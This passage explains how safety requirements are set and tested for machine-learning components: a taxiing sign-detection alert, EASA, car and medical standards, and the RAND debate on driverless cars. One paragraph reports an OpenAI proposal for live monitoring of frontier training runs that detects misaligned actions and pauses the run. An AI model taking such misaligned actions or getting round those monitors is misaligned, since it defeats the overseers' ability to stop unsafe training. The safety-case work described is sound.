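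The system has very little time to meet it. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s, an aircraft covers 46 m during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The camera has to pick up the sign from at most 85 m away. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network examines 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the images are independent, then

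$$P(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals the target when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which reduces the probability of a missed sign to about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the target.

The developers then have to test whether the network's miss rate really is that low. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average in a sample can be from the true average:

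$$\eta \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of test images, $\epsilon$ is the tolerable error in the measured rate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a larger error. Pai sets $\epsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta$ to 0.001. This gives $\eta$ = 26,393 independent images of signs. If the network misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, with at least 99.9% confidence.

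Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so the number is pessimistic, as Pai acknowledges. A bell-curve approximation gives about 7,000. An aircraft manufacturer could manage either number, mainly because the target is so lenient.

### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent. They show the same sign in the same light, through the same lens, within little more than a second. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides the sign in the next. In the extreme case, the network fails on all 12 images or none, and the probability of a missed sign is 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

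Far milder clustering is enough to exceed the target. Suppose the network misses 90% of images in low sun, which affects one approach in a hundred, and about 9.2% of images the rest of the time. Its average miss rate is exactly 0.1, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it misses nearly every sign in low sun. These are about 1% of all signs, or 50 times the target.

The formula also gives implausible results for better networks. If the miss rate is 2% per image, the formula implies that the probability of missing a sign is below one in a billion, which is too low to be credible for a camera and a network. The more modest figure for a miss rate of 10% comes from the same multiplication, so there is reason to doubt it too.

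Pai accepts that the images are not independent and that the formula's condition is therefore not met, but gives two replies. The first is that the requirements meet the target by construction. This is true only within the model, because the step from 2 in 10,000 to 0.1 per image assumed independence. The second is that random failure is the tolerable worst case, because it lies between a network that always detects the sign and one that never does. But clustered failures also lie in that range, and they can be much worse than random ones.

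The second reply is better. Pai uses the formula only to set requirements and tells developers not to rely on it when checking that a system meets them. They have to test the system on real sequences of correlated images, including against the original target of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A network whose errors cluster would fail that test, though it could pass a check of only the miss rate for single images.

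Testing the original target directly may not take much longer. By the rule of three, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would demonstrate it with 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would do so with 99.9%. The approaches must be independent of each other, but the 12 images within each one need not be. Pai's 26,393 images must also be independent, so they would have to come from about 26,000 approaches, or 13,000 flights. Engineers can still use the limit of 0.1 as a rough design goal before they have a complete system to test.

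### An alert with no sign there

Pai's fault tree has separate branches for missing alerts and unnecessary alerts, but the derivation covers only missing alerts. The derivation assumes that nothing on the airfield looks like a "No Entry" sign and considers only approaches where a sign is present. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and concedes that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

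The same formula gives an idea of what is missing. Suppose the network also reports a sign in 10% of images without one, again independently.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Missed signs per million approaches | False alerts per million sets of 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4,300 |
| 6 | 50 | 540 |
| 7 | 540 | 50 |

Requiring either 5 or 6 detections would meet the target of at most 200 missed signs per million, and a designer who looks only at misses might well prefer 5. Ten minutes of taxiing produce about 500 sets of images, so the crew would get a false alert about once every four times they taxied if 6 detections were required, compared with two every time if 5 were.

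A false-alarm rate of 1% per image would almost eliminate these alerts if the errors were independent. They won't be, because a network that mistakes a particular speed sign for a "No Entry" sign will probably do so in all 12 images. Pilots who taxi past that speed sign every day would be prone to alarm fatigue.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, and it produces the same error whenever it gets the same input. The main guideline, DO-178C, therefore doesn't use software failure rates. Instead, it sets out a development process that becomes more rigorous as the consequences of failure get worse, with five levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A supplement lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests.

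A trained network is just as deterministic, but nobody wrote its function line by line, so reviewers can't trace each line to a requirement. Pai argues that a failure probability does make sense for a network, because the inputs vary and the network gets a certain share of them wrong.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving towards combining process and statistics. In the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects developers to assign an assurance level in the usual way and to define performance metrics. If the safety assessment needs numbers, those metrics must give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. EASA sets no fixed weighting of misses against false alarms. Developers have to list the ways the component can fail and assess the effects of each, so a safety assessment like the one for the taxiing alert would have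 to include the false alarms that Pai postponed.

The concept paper also addresses two of the problems with Pai's example. EASA warns that bounds on a model's error are averages, and asks developers to look for conditions where errors are concentrated and to restrict or redesign the system accordingly. Low sun would be one such condition. EASA also tells developers who duplicate a function for extra reliability to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. That advice concerns separate components, but it also applies to 12 images from one camera.

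For now, EASA will consider machine learning applications only where no part of the learned component is at assurance level A or B, the two highest for airborne systems. The taxiing alert, whose failures have minor consequences, is well below that limit, but a network that flies an airliner by itself would be excluded.

All of this is guidance rather than law. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, and took comments until August.

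EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal approval if someone independently checks everything it produces. But EASA added that a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, training and a way to override the system.

Developers still have to decide for themselves how to meet these objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods. Two manufacturers could therefore offer very different evidence for the same miss rate, and the authority would have to judge both.

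### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, which carmakers have long used, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. *ISO 21448* (2022) covers failures that can happen when every part works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. Developers who follow it identify situations in which the system's limitations could cause harm, and search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. Failing to brake and braking unnecessarily can both count as hazardous behaviour. Developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and collect statistical evidence from simulation, test tracks and road driving to show that they have met them. *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including how to manage training data and how to argue that a component meets its safety requirements. Like *ISO 21448*, it leaves developers to set the limits on each type of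 error.

*UL 4600*, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case but does not set a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. It lists many things that could go wrong, and developers are expected to address each relevant item or explain why they need not. Someone independent must assess the safety case. After release, developers must keep measuring whether the claims in the safety case are still true, which a single test before launch cannot show.

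These standards mostly call for a sound process backed by statistics, and they allow proofs but don't require them. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory. The US braking rule, which includes track tests for failures to brake and for needless braking, is binding but much narrower.

Medical regulators can often count both kinds of error, which makes their job easier in one respect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects makers of diagnostic software to report sensitivity (another word for recall) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Before the trial, the developers committed to showing that the program missed fewer than 15% of cases and raised false alarms on fewer than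 17.5% of healthy patients. The measured rates were about 13% and 10%.

A miss rate of 13% would be unacceptable in an automatic brake, but the disease progresses slowly, and patients with a clear result come back for another test a year later, which makes many misses recoverable. For a product like this, the FDA relies mainly on a trial with patients. It also reviews how the company develops and changes its software, but it does not require a proof about the network.

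AI companies have begun to apply the idea to training their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover training but not deployment. They recommend live monitoring with high recall for misaligned actions, and alerts that can page staff and automatically pause the run. A safety case would also have to state how often the monitor stops a harmless run.

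### Two ways to get an approval wrong

A regulator can mistakenly approve an unsafe system or reject one that would have saved lives. Requiring more evidence makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, much as lowering a detection threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more might die while the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves as an answer to his question. The study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

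Kalra and Groves found that, in the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they explored. The difference between the two policies ranged from almost none to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting. Early deployment does well because even a small improvement in safety saves lives every year, and because cars on the road help developers improve the next version. Waiting could match it only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

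Waymo's record casts some doubt on that last judgement. If the company's figures are right, it achieved a large reduction in serious crashes with a small fleet, which has driven less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. But that doesn't make waiting harmless, because people kept dying in ordinary cars while Waymo was improving.

A bigger difficulty is that the policy takes effect when a car is 10% safer than human drivers, and nobody can tell when a car has reached that point. Confirming a death rate 10% below the human one would take about 51 billion miles of driving, calculated with the method Kalra and Paddock used in 2016. An authority has to decide long before then, with some chance of being wrong. Suppose it thinks that a car is either 10% safer than human drivers or 50% more dangerous. Approval reduces expected deaths only if the probability that the car is more dangerous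 is below one in six. This is Elkan's threshold rule with a cost ratio of 5. The RAND comparison shows how many deaths delay can cause when a car really is safer, but the authority can't use it to determine whether a particular car is safer.

A limited release makes either mistake less harmful. Over 100 million miles, the more dangerous car would on average cause about half a death more than human drivers. If injuries rise in proportion to deaths, it would also cause about 115 reported injuries over that distance, compared with about 77 for human drivers. That difference is large enough to notice, so the authority could stop the release before expanding it.

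The safety engineer Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, objects to defining safety as an average improvement, because an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over some distance, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, and a fleet of driverless cars kills 60 in vehicles and 30 on foot. The fleet kills 10% fewer people overall but 50% more pedestrians, most of whom never chose to have anything to do with driverless cars. Koopman also argues that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and hits someone can't use twenty years without an accident as a defence, and he sees no reason to let a company do so.

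This doesn't disprove RAND's arithmetic. In the example, refusing the cars means ten more deaths over that distance, and a regulator who insists on protecting pedestrians first has to accept those deaths. But Koopman's argument implies that a safety case needs separate claims about pedestrians, cyclists and people in wheelchairs, and about behaviour such as stopping at red lights, even if the cars are already safer than human drivers on average. Most of those claims take far less driving to check than a death rate does.

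The harm an authority does by waiting also depends on how dangerous the current system is. Airliners already have very few fatal accidents, so EASA's refusal to consider learned components at the two highest assurance levels probably causes few deaths. A similar refusal for cars would leave driving to humans, whose driving kills tens of thousands of people on American roads every year.
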